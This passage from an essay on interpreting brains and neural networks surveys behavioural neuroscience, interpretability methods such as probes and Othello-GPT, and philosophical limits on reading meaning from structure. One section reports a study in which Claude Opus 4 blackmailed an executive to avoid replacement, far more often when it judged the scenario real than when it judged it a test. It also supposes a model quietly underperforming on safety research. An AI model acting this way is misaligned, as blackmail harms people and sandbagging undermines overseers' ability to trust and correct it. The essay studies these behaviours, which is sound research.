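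These experiments show that an observer who does not record what an animal is doing can mistake neural activity related to movement for noise or for part of a decision. They provide less evidence about natural settings, because a mouse with its head fixed between two water spouts cannot behave as it would in a field. Most of the variance also remained unexplained, and activity that accompanies a whisker movement does not necessarily represent it.

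The finding also does not extend to every species. Bharath Talluri, Incheol Kang and colleagues reported in 2023 that movement creates very little activity in the visual cortex of primates, according to a summary from the US National Eye Institute. The little they found came from changes in what the animal saw when its eyes moved. Even in visual areas where behaviour does matter, it is only one influence. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) combined stimuli, behaviour and the brain's internal rhythms in one model, which accounted for 27% of the variability of single neurons. The paper found that the stimulus affected those neurons most.

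### The same neurons in a chair and in the open

A better way to test whether the setting matters is to record the same neurons in two settings. In *Neuroethology of natural actions in freely moving monkeys*, Lanzarini, Maranesi and colleagues (2025) made wireless recordings from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. They recorded the neurons first while the monkeys were restrained, as in most earlier experiments, and then while they moved freely. The neurons often encoded the same hand and mouth actions differently in the two situations. Some responded selectively to actions that a restrained monkey cannot perform, so no experiment under restraint could have shown what they responded to.

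Lanzarini and colleagues also tested how well neural activity from one setting could decode actions in the other, and concluded that activity during free movement was richer and generalised better. Another 2025 study of freely moving macaques, *Frontal cortex encodes action goals and social context*, reported that frontal neurons distinguished between motor acts, such as grasping, even when the movements were identical. A cell that looks like a "grasping neuron" when the monkey sits in a laboratory chair may therefore need a more specific or different label.

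A natural setting does not always change the results. Alasfour and Gilja (2024), in *Consistent spectro-spatial features of human ECoG successfully decode naturalistic behavioral states*, mention earlier work on hospital patients who had electrodes on their brains for epilepsy treatment. When these patients moved spontaneously, the electrical changes matched those found in traditional experiments. In their own study, Alasfour and Gilja used such recordings to try to tell whether five patients were talking or watching television. The best region and frequency band gave the right answer 69% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. People had to watch days of video to label what the patients were doing.

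One experiment reversed the order that Krakauer and colleagues recommend. Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck (2022), in *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, used recordings of at most 31 cells at a time in the prefrontal cortex of rats that had learned to play the game with a person. They gave the neural data alone to a program, which divided each game into a sequence of recurring brain states. They compared these states with the video only afterwards. The changes of state tended to coincide with events in the game. One state usually occurred while the rat was shut in the starting box, and another while someone carried it back there. A third was common when the rat darted forward, though it also occurred at other times.

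An observer can find a pattern before she has any hypothesis about behaviour, and can even use it to discover behaviour she had not thought to look for. Bagi and colleagues searched this way by collecting the video clips in which each state was active, but until they watched the clips, they had only numbered states. The experiment is evidence against a strict rule that behavioural study must come first, but it supports the view that an observer needs to see the behaviour at some stage. It also helped that the rats were playing a game, because a dull setting would have produced fewer states to find.

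### Labels that change with the dataset

In interpretability research, the nearest equivalent of a laboratory setting is a narrow dataset. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed the danger of relying on one in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of the language model Google released in 2018. Researchers often labelled a neuron by collecting the sentences that activated it most strongly and looking for what they shared. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences from one dataset could suggest a clear, simple meaning, while those from another suggested a different one. They attributed this partly to the way BERT arranges its representations and partly to each dataset covering only a small part of the English that people could write. They recommended checking every label on several datasets.

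BERT is now a very old model, and many researchers have replaced single neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, which usually look easier to interpret. People still name these units by examining what activates them, so the same risk remains. Two of the critiques that Friedman and Duede cite are relevant to this risk. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on these units with simpler methods under difficult conditions, including tests on data that differed from the training data, and found that the units gave no consistent advantage. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes built on the units were worse than ordinary ones at recognising kinds of harmful requests that were absent from training.

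The second result counts against rejecting internal methods in general. The ordinary probes also read a model's activations, and they worked well on the new requests, but a particular way of dividing the activations into named units did not. A label that holds across many datasets is better supported than one that holds on only one, though even a large collection of text may not resemble what users will type next year.

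### When a model recognises a test

Language models sometimes write that they think they are in a test, and Friedman and Duede warn that a model's behaviour may change when it detects that it is being observed. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it could prevent its own replacement by blackmailing an executive. They asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

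This comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since whatever led the model to conclude that it was or wasn't being tested might also have affected its choice. But the gap is large enough that an investigator who sees a model behave well in a staged scenario has to ask whether it would do the same with a real customer.

The apparent purpose of a task could affect a model's behaviour even if the model did not suspect it was being tested. For example, a model might write worse code when its instructions describe a task as safety research than when they describe the same task as research to make AI more capable, and never mention the difference.

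A benchmark that presented every task in the same way could not reveal this, however many tasks it contained. Someone who had watched the model work on both kinds of project might suspect it, much as biologists understood the fish's electric sense better after following the fish as it hunted.

### What controlled tests add

But watching this imaginary model at work would not show that the description made it do safety research badly. In everyday work, safety research may also be harder than other research or come with vaguer instructions, and either could be the cause. To rule these out, an investigator would have to keep the tasks alike and change only the description.

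Natural behaviour mixes causes in animals too. A mouse that sees a hawk also runs, breathes faster and moves its whiskers, so a neuron that becomes active at that moment could be responding to any of these. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* (2022) therefore concentrates on a single movement, a startle-like fidget, in mice that were watching pictures. In that study, 47% of the neurons recorded in visual areas showed significant activity along with fidgets, and the fidgets did not alter the neurons' responses to the pictures. The paper argues that free behaviour is too varied to interpret easily, even with several cameras.

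Krakauer accepts the need for such simplification. In a 2026 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he defined behaviour as "hopefully, ecologically valid actions" in pursuit of goals, but added that researchers have to devise shorter, more manageable versions of it. His 2017 paper credits many of neuroscience's most productive moments to people who found clever ways to bring part of an animal's natural world into a repeatable experiment.

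Researchers who know how an animal behaves naturally can check whether an experiment has worked. Young zebrafish turn both eyes inwards when they detect prey and, according to Krakauer and colleagues, at no other time. When researchers hold a fish still in agar and show it artificial prey on a screen, they can tell from its eyes whether it is hunting. There is no equally reliable sign that a language model is treating a test as real, and a model that suspects it is being tested may write nothing about it.

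Ordinary use may also never bring out the state that an investigator most wants to understand. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only in a situation that arises once in a million conversations. Someone who read ten thousand randomly chosen conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Reading ordinary conversations is not a severe test of the hypothesis that a model has no rare dangerous behaviour, because a model that had one would probably pass too. The investigator could stage the situation, but the model might recognise it as staged. Or she could look inside the network for whatever would produce the behaviour, since it may be present in the weights before any conversation triggers it.

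## The case for intervening inside the system

An investigator looking for a rare danger in a network's weights has to know which internal states affect the network's output. A state could correlate perfectly with danger and have no effect on the output, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability often change a state and see how the output changes. Supporters of this approach think it can show what a state represents even if nobody has watched the system in ordinary use, because a researcher can create conditions inside the network that ordinary use might never produce.

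### Information, use and error

Chalmers says that most theories of content rely on an information principle, a use principle, or both. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some cells in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge at a certain angle, so they represent edges at that angle. According to the use principle, a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. If amplifying a pattern of activations makes a model write about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Chalmers notes that the information principle seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle works better for those concepts, but often leaves their content indeterminate.

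Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a model's input:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

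Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects this is because the model has classified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could look for a state that carries information about parts of speech, change it from "verb" to "noun", and see whether BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical. Harding's test for misrepresentation relies on correcting a state, and her test for use relies on ablating one, which means removing information from it.

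Not everyone thinks the third condition is needed. Chalmers thinks any good theory of content has to allow for it, but he doesn't regard it as part of what fixes content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its criteria. But errors are useful to an investigator because they can separate the information a state carries from how the system uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose prism glasses flip her view, so that she reaches left for a cup on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so a theory based only on information can't explain her mistake as a misrepresentation.

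The way a brain state is used may also help show what it means. For example, a state might usually occur when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the person then whistles and holds out a dog biscuit, the state's effects suit dogs and not horses, which is a reason to say that the state means "dog" and that the person has mistaken the horse for one. An investigator could test this by producing the state artificially and seeing what the person does next.

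### Why information is cheap

Almost anything inside a system carries information about something. If that were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent her excitement, as Baker and colleagues point out. A cell in the visual cortex could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture all at once. Language models would face no special barrier to representing the world, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes, but neither would thermometers.

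Information can also be present in a form that the rest of the system can't readily use. The signals leaving the eye contain what the brain needs to tell a cup from a telephone, but the brain must process them much further to make the difference explicit.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a network in which one half of a layer contains a good model of the world and later layers read only the other half. A probe trained on the whole layer would find the model, even though the model has no effect on the output. They think something like this could easily happen in practice, because a layer with many units has so many combinations of units that one will probably track some simple fact about the world.

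They also warn that the information a probe finds may already have been in the input. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough picture of geography and social structure, so a probe that finds geography in a language model may be detecting a property of the text rather than of the model. They suggest checking whether an equally simple probe would succeed on the raw input, or on the output of a random function.

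### Seeing and doing

There is also a formal reason why watching is weaker than intervening. Suppose a researcher records two units, X and Y, which are each on half the time and match 90% of the time. More than one circuit could produce this record. X might switch on and off at random while Y copies it 90% of the time, or Y might switch at random while X copies it 90% of the time.

| | X drives Y | Y drives X |
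|---|---|---|
| Both on | 45% | 45% |
| Both off | 45% | 45% |
| Only X on | 5% | 5% |
| Only Y on | 5% | 5% |
| Y on when the researcher forces X on | 90% | 50% |

The first four rows are identical, so no amount of this kind of recording could distinguish the circuits, but forcing X on does so quickly. The order of events might help, since a cause can't come after its effect, but even if X always changes just before Y, an unrecorded third unit could be driving both.

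Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general version of this point, the causal hierarchy theorem. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three layers of questions: which things tend to occur together, what would happen if someone changed something, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. The theorem implies that, for almost all systems, answers at one layer don't settle every question at the next. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the result to cases where a researcher describes a detailed system with a simpler model.

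In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug looked effective because the doctors had given it to the patients it would help. A probe can mislead in the same way if a state is active only in cases where something else produces the right output.

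The theorem applies to someone who has data from a system but doesn't know its mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues note that a scientist who knows the mechanism can deduce or simulate what an intervention would do. Nobody knows a brain's mechanism well enough to do this, so the theorem is a strong argument for stimulating neurons as well as recording them. Engineers do have an artificial network's weights, which determine the result of every possible intervention on it. Intervening is one way for them to work out what the weights already imply, and usually the only practical way.

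### Activation patching and the Eiffel Tower

The Eiffel Tower example of activation patching comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses. They corrupted the tower's name in the input to the language model GPT-J, then tested which saved activations would restore the answer "Paris". Restoring the last word's activations in the final layer worked best, as expected, because the answer comes directly from that layer. Certain activations in a middle layer had the next largest effect. Researchers could then retrain that middle layer so that the model answered "Rome" instead. The edited model's output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

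The travel advice is better evidence than the answer "Rome" because nobody had trained the model to give it. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the model did not answer "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit may have changed how the model continues certain words rather than a general belief about where the tower is. Patching also tests one proposition at a time, and the researchers had to choose it in advance. Finding where a model handles a known fact is easier than finding out what an unknown state means.

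In an older experiment, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at one value and positive text when they fixed it at another. Fixing the neuron's value is more informative than disabling a part, which gave Jonas and Kording their "Donkey Kong transistor", because the two settings had opposite and specific effects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the neuron as a model of the reviewer's feelings, but it could equally be a model of the text's tone, and fixing its value would have the same effect either way.

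### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment combining a probe with an intervention is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour, and every move must flip at least one disc.

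Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can move, and it received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

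They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, but a better comparison is the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. That probe was wrong only about 26% of the time, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. More than a third of the best probe's improvement over guessing therefore didn't depend on training the network.

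Researchers who name the units of a sparse autoencoder need a similar control. If they could name just as many units in an autoencoder fitted to a network with random weights, the names would be poor evidence of what the trained network had learned.

The researchers edited this information to test whether Othello-GPT used it. They gave the model part of a game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated the adjustment in later layers, which would otherwise have partly restored the original board. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error.

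Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked equally well on another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Someone watching Othello-GPT continue real games would never see it deal with those boards, however long they watched. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that interventions can go beyond natural behaviour.

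The edits also satisfy Harding's third condition. After an edit, the model's internal state is wrong about the actual game, and its predictions are wrong in just the way one would expect if that state represented the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also used edits to measure how much each square contributed to a prediction. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. In a second model, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy. The researchers suggest that an experienced Othello player could look at the first pattern and guess what the model had learned to do, without being told how it was trained. Interventions can therefore sometimes reveal a system's purpose when its history is unknown.

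But the player would have to know Othello, as the researchers had to. They used the rules to label the squares for the probe and to work out which moves were legal after an edit. They also judged each edit by the model's output, which is behaviour in a test. The experiment shows that one can do without natural behaviour, but it relied on outside knowledge and test behaviour.

### "Mine" and "yours"

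Li, Hopkins and colleagues had found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, did badly at telling black discs from white ones. They concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy of linear probes rose from at most 75% to 99.6%. These labels suit the model's task because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to each.

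Nanda and colleagues also made editing easier by adding a single vector in each layer to push the activations towards "mine", "yours" or "empty", instead of making many small adjustments. Flipping a disc this way produced an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method.

So both sets of labels passed the intervention test. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours", and an edit that changes one label also changes the other. Nanda and colleagues' labels are better because a much simpler probe can read them, and because some of the model's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, use only every second move.

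### Later tests of world models

Othello-GPT is tiny and old by the standards of 2026, but other researchers have repeated and extended the work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and compared what they had learned. The paper presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

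Other results show that the model's internal board only partly explains its predictions. Nanda and colleagues expected the model to compute the board first and the legal moves afterwards. From about the middle of the game, however, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut may be enough by then, because fewer squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to have more than one way of finding a move. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg likewise cite evidence that it combines its model of the board with brittle rules of thumb.

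They also disagree with Keyon Vafa and others about whether good performance shows that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. In their view, whether a system has a world model depends on how it works inside. They suspect that a general-purpose language model will at best have local world models, which explain its output on some subjects but not others.

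### Several explanations of one network

Researchers often want to explain a whole computation rather than a single state. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces a certain behaviour, and treat its components as steps in a simple algorithm. Barez and colleagues point out that describing activations one at a time leaves out how they combine to produce behaviour.

Causal abstraction is a way of testing such explanations. A researcher proposes an algorithm and maps each of its variables to some of the network's activations. She runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations for one variable from one run into the other, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. If the outputs agree after every possible swap, the match is perfect.

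Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can calculate this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

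Only two candidate algorithms were tested on this network, and both matched it perfectly, each in several different places. A search in the other direction, starting from circuits, found many that reproduced the network's output without error, and each had several valid interpretations. These rival accounts passed the causal tests but disagree about what the same units represent.

Larger networks might be different, because their richer tasks give each explanation more ways to fail. But they also have far more places where an explanation could match, and nobody can check them all.

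*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem with the mapping. Researchers usually require it to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. The paper proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The mapping itself can supply the algorithm, much as a long enough codebook can turn a shopping list into *Hamlet* because the codebook contains the play. Once researchers allow more complicated mappings, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

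### What defenders can say

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do in their definition of a world model to avoid trivial cases. This restriction is more than a convenience if the rest of the system has to be able to use a state. Neuroscientists often treat information that a linear decoder can read as being in a usable format, and the layers of a neural network rely heavily on weighted sums. Othello-GPT is an encouraging example, since researchers needed a complicated probe only because they had chosen the wrong labels. But this doesn't prove that every network stores everything so simply. Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers need some assumption about how networks encode information before they can learn much from interventions, and the interventions alone do not justify that assumption.

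Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues allow that researchers might only need an explanation to predict a network's behaviour or help them control it. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice may not care which of two successful explanations is correct. The choice matters more to someone who wants a thought log, since the two explanations could put different entries in it. For people who want a single answer, Méloux and colleagues discuss using stricter criteria or requiring several kinds of evidence to agree.

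Even if everyone agreed on one mapping, intervening would still leave some content undetermined. An engineer who forced Dennett's coin checker into state Q could learn that Q means roughly "accept this", but not which country's coin the checker is supposed to detect.

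## Does structure alone single out one interpretation?

The argument that internal structure is enough relied on the premise that a rich enough relational structure fits only one interpretation, or very few. Suppose the engineer with the unlabelled device has found out, by recording and intervening, how every internal state relates to every other. The premise implies that she could work out what at least some of the states mean. Whether she can do this depends largely on what she already knows about the world outside the device.

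### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their own experience. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that on this view they know almost nothing about that world. Two collections share a structure in this sense if their members and relations correspond, as those of a map and its territory do, even if the relations are of different kinds. For example, if someone draws a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

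Relations with a given structure are easy to find, which makes it hard for structure alone to single out one interpretation. Suppose a device has three internal states, A, B and C, where A leads to B and B leads to C. We can take any three things, such as the Moon, a teaspoon and Napoleon, and define a relation that holds only from the Moon to the teaspoon and from the teaspoon to Napoleon. The three things then have the same structure as the three states. There are six ways to pair the states with the things, and we can define a suitable relation for each. Saying that the world contains some relation with this structure therefore means only that it contains at least three things. The same objection applies to a device with a million states, except that the world would need to contain at least a million things.

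One could reply that this relation is only a list of pairs. Newman considered a rule excluding such relations, which he called "fictitious". He answered that once things have names, one can usually find a relation that is more than a list but just as useless, such as "their names come from different alphabets". Russell's defender would then have to say which relations are important, and Newman saw no way to do this if all anyone knows about a relation is which things it connects.

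Causal relations are a better candidate. The example above fails if the relation in the world has to be causal, because the Moon does not produce teaspoons. Newman made a similar suggestion at the end of his paper. He thought Russell could keep most of his theory by admitting that people directly know what it is for two events to be causally next to each other. But this is knowledge of what a relation is, not just of its structure. Requiring a causal relation also leaves many possible interpretations, since A, B and C could still stand for a spark, a burning fuse and a firework, or for a cloud, a shower and a flood.

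Votsis writes in *Is Structure Not Enough* that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in 1985. Philosophers still disagree about how damaging its objection is. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that there are some relations that make a theory true, so we know little more than how many things exist. On the second, we know a good deal, because we know how objects are related even though we don't know which objects they are. The engineer is in the second position, because she can see which parts of the device affect which others. Her knowledge of the device is not trivial, but she has not yet connected it to anything outside the device.

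### One gate, two functions

The gate that computes either "and" or "or", depending on which voltage stands for "true", shows how this can go wrong even when the list of candidates is short. Its full table is:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
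| High | Low | Low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| High | High | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If 1 means "true", the fourth column is the table for AND and the last is the table for OR. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, credit an engineer, Ralph Slutz, with essentially this example in about 1950. They conclude that if we consider such a gate alone, there is no fact about which of the two functions it computes.

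Nothing in the gate seems to favour either reading. A high voltage is no more like truth than a low one. The high output occurs in only one row out of four, but this fits both readings, since AND is true in only one row and OR is false in only one. Connecting the gate to others doesn't settle the matter either. If the labels are reversed throughout a circuit, every AND becomes an OR and every OR becomes an AND, while NOT gates remain NOT gates because they still turn each value into its opposite. The new description fits the circuit's behaviour as well as the old one.

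Fresco and colleagues point out that few functions stay the same, as NOT does, when one reverses the labels. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 4 do. With five inputs, only 1 in 65,536 does. Components with more inputs are therefore more likely to have two readings, though reversing the labels never produces more than two.

A larger circuit may still make one reading more plausible. Suppose a circuit adds three-digit binary numbers when high voltage is read as 1, so that it turns 010 and 011 into 101 (2 + 3 = 5). When high voltage is read as 0, the same voltages are 101, 100 and 010 (5, 4 and 2). On this reading, the circuit adds its inputs, adds one more, and drops anything that doesn't fit into three digits. An engineer would choose the simpler description and would probably be right, but she would be relying on her knowledge that people build adders and have little use for the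 alternative, not on the circuit's structure alone.

The same problem arises when voltages vary continuously. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box that outputs the sum of its two input voltages, so that 2 volts and 3 volts produce 5 volts. The box adds if each voltage stands for its number of volts, but if each stands for ten raised to that number, the same box multiplies 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. They think a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects is similarly ambiguous, since its cell body could be adding, or multiplying by adding logarithms. They use research on this neuron to illustrate how scientists can choose between such descriptions by looking beyond the part itself.

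It may also be unclear where one state ends and another begins. Fresco and colleagues discuss a device with three voltage levels, adapted from an example of Shagrir's. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If high means 1, the device computes OR when medium is counted as high and AND when medium is counted as low. This kind of ambiguity may matter more for brains, where no designer has decided which differences in firing separate one state from another.

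In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a robot arm with pressure sensors on its gripping surface, connected to a gate whose output is high when at least one input is high. If pressure produces a high voltage, the output is high when there is pressure on the left or the right, and OR explains what the arm does. If pressure produces a low voltage, the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains what the arm does. Since the gate is the same in both cases, Shagrir concludes that something outside it determines which function explains the arm's behaviour, and he thinks this is what the voltages represent.

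The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She thinks that the gate's causal organisation is fully definite, and that the relevant outside facts are causal ones about which voltages reach it. On her view, we can explain the arm's movements without mentioning meaning. This seems right about the movements, but it does not help someone who has only the gate. That person would have to find out how the sensors work, which they could do by taking the robot apart, without seeing it pick anything up. What counts as "inside" therefore matters a great deal. Shagrir adds that the same ambiguity can arise for an entire system, in which case even examining the whole robot might not settle the interpretation.

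### Symmetry as a measure

Mathematicians can describe exactly what a structure leaves open by using automorphisms, or symmetries, which rearrange its members while preserving all the relations among them. Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, link the ambiguous gates to a debate about symmetries in mathematics. One of their examples is the whole numbers under addition. If every number is swapped with its negative, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes −2 + −3 = −5, which is also true. Addition alone therefore cannot determine which of two numbers is 1 and which is −1. Including multiplication in the structure removes this symmetry and distinguishes the two, because the same swap turns 2 × 3 = 6 into −2 × −3 = −6, which is false.

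Swapping true with false and AND with OR leaves the laws of logic intact, so logic cannot determine which reading of a gate is right. Doherty argued in earlier work that a strict structuralist might have to say that 0 and 1 are the same digit, because they share all their structural properties. Doherty and Dewhurst think structuralists can avoid this absurd result, because an investigator can accept that two states are different while admitting that the structure does not determine which is which.

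If she already knows what kind of thing a set of states is about, and the structures match, the number of correct-looking ways to pair them equals the number of symmetries:

| Unlabelled structure | What the investigator knows it represents | Pairings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Three points 4, 8 and 10 units apart | Three towns with the same spacing | 1 |
| Eight evenly spaced points on a line | Eight places along a straight track | 2 |
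| Eight evenly spaced points in a ring | Eight compass directions | 16 |
| A continuous ring | All horizontal directions | Infinitely many |

The ring of eight has 16 symmetries because one can rotate it to eight positions and reflect it in each. There are 40,320 ways to pair eight states with eight directions, and the structure rules out all but 16. One anchor, such as knowing that a certain state means north, reduces the 16 pairings to two. Also knowing which of that state's neighbours means north-east leaves one.

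A structure with no symmetry needs no anchors of this kind. A network of plain, two-way links needs at least six nodes to lack symmetry, but as networks get larger, the proportion with any symmetry tends towards zero. This would help someone trying to read a brain from its wiring, but evolution and engineers do not choose networks at random, and many useful designs contain repeated or mirror-image parts. Measurements also contain errors, so an investigator may be unable to tell a slightly irregular ring from a perfect one.

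The count also assumes that the investigator knows what kind of thing the states represent. A ring of eight states could stand for compass directions or for the eight phases of the Moon. No symmetry of the ring maps a compass direction to a phase of the Moon, so counting symmetries does not measure this uncertainty.

### Locatello's result on independent factors

Machine-learning researchers met a similar problem when they tried to get networks to learn, from unlabelled pictures, to store each separate cause of variation, such as an object's size or brightness, in its own part of the representation. They call this a disentangled representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn such a representation from arbitrary unlabelled data without further assumptions.

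The case of two bell-shaped, or Gaussian, variables shows why. Let x be an object's size and y its brightness, each measured from its average and scaled so that its variance is 1. Suppose that they vary independently. Now define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

Roughly, u is high for large, bright objects and v for large, dark ones. Both are Gaussian with variance 1. The average of u × v is half the variance of x minus half the variance of y, which is zero, so u and v are uncorrelated. For Gaussian variables like these, that means they are also independent. A plot of many objects forms a round cloud that looks the same whichever pair of axes one uses.

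The pictures alone therefore give a network no basis for using size and brightness rather than u and v. If the network stores u and v separately, changing an object's size will alter both. Training on more pictures would not help, because both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees.

The problem remains even if the cloud is not round. Suppose that size and brightness are equally likely to take any value between two limits, so the points fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the square look like a diamond, so an investigator who knew that the factors were mixed only by a rotation could turn it back. She could not rule out quarter turns and reflections, but these only swap the factors or reverse their scales. However, the theorem also allows more complicated mixtures. One can stretch the square into a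 round cloud, rotate the cloud, and squeeze it back into a square. The new factors are independent and evenly spread, yet each depends on both size and brightness.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. The world may have regularities that a method can use if its designers build in suitable assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. The theorem also concerns only how often each observation occurs. A film may contain more information than that, since an object that comes closer to the camera looks larger while its brightness may stay the same.

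Their experiments still suggest that the difficulty is real. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of pictures, and could not reliably pick out the good models without using the correct labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that choosing settings that had worked on other data beat choosing a model at random only 59.3% of the time. These were small models trained on mostly artificial pictures, so the figure may not apply to later systems, but the theorem applies to models of any size.

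### A mouse on a track

In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) tried to find the structure of a brain's activity before connecting it with behaviour. They fitted mice with tiny microscopes that recorded around 500 cells at once in the hippocampus, a region known to represent place. The mice ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track with water at both ends. The researchers listed which cells were active at each moment. A program then arranged these moments in a space with few dimensions, placing moments with similar activity close together. The program received no information about what the mice were doing.

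The patterns formed five dense clusters, which the researchers labelled A to E. Brain activity moved among them in a regular cycle that passed through C twice, in two different forms. Within each form of C, the activity lay along a line. The researchers found all this from the recordings alone, and someone could guess from it that the animal was repeating some activity with two similar halves.

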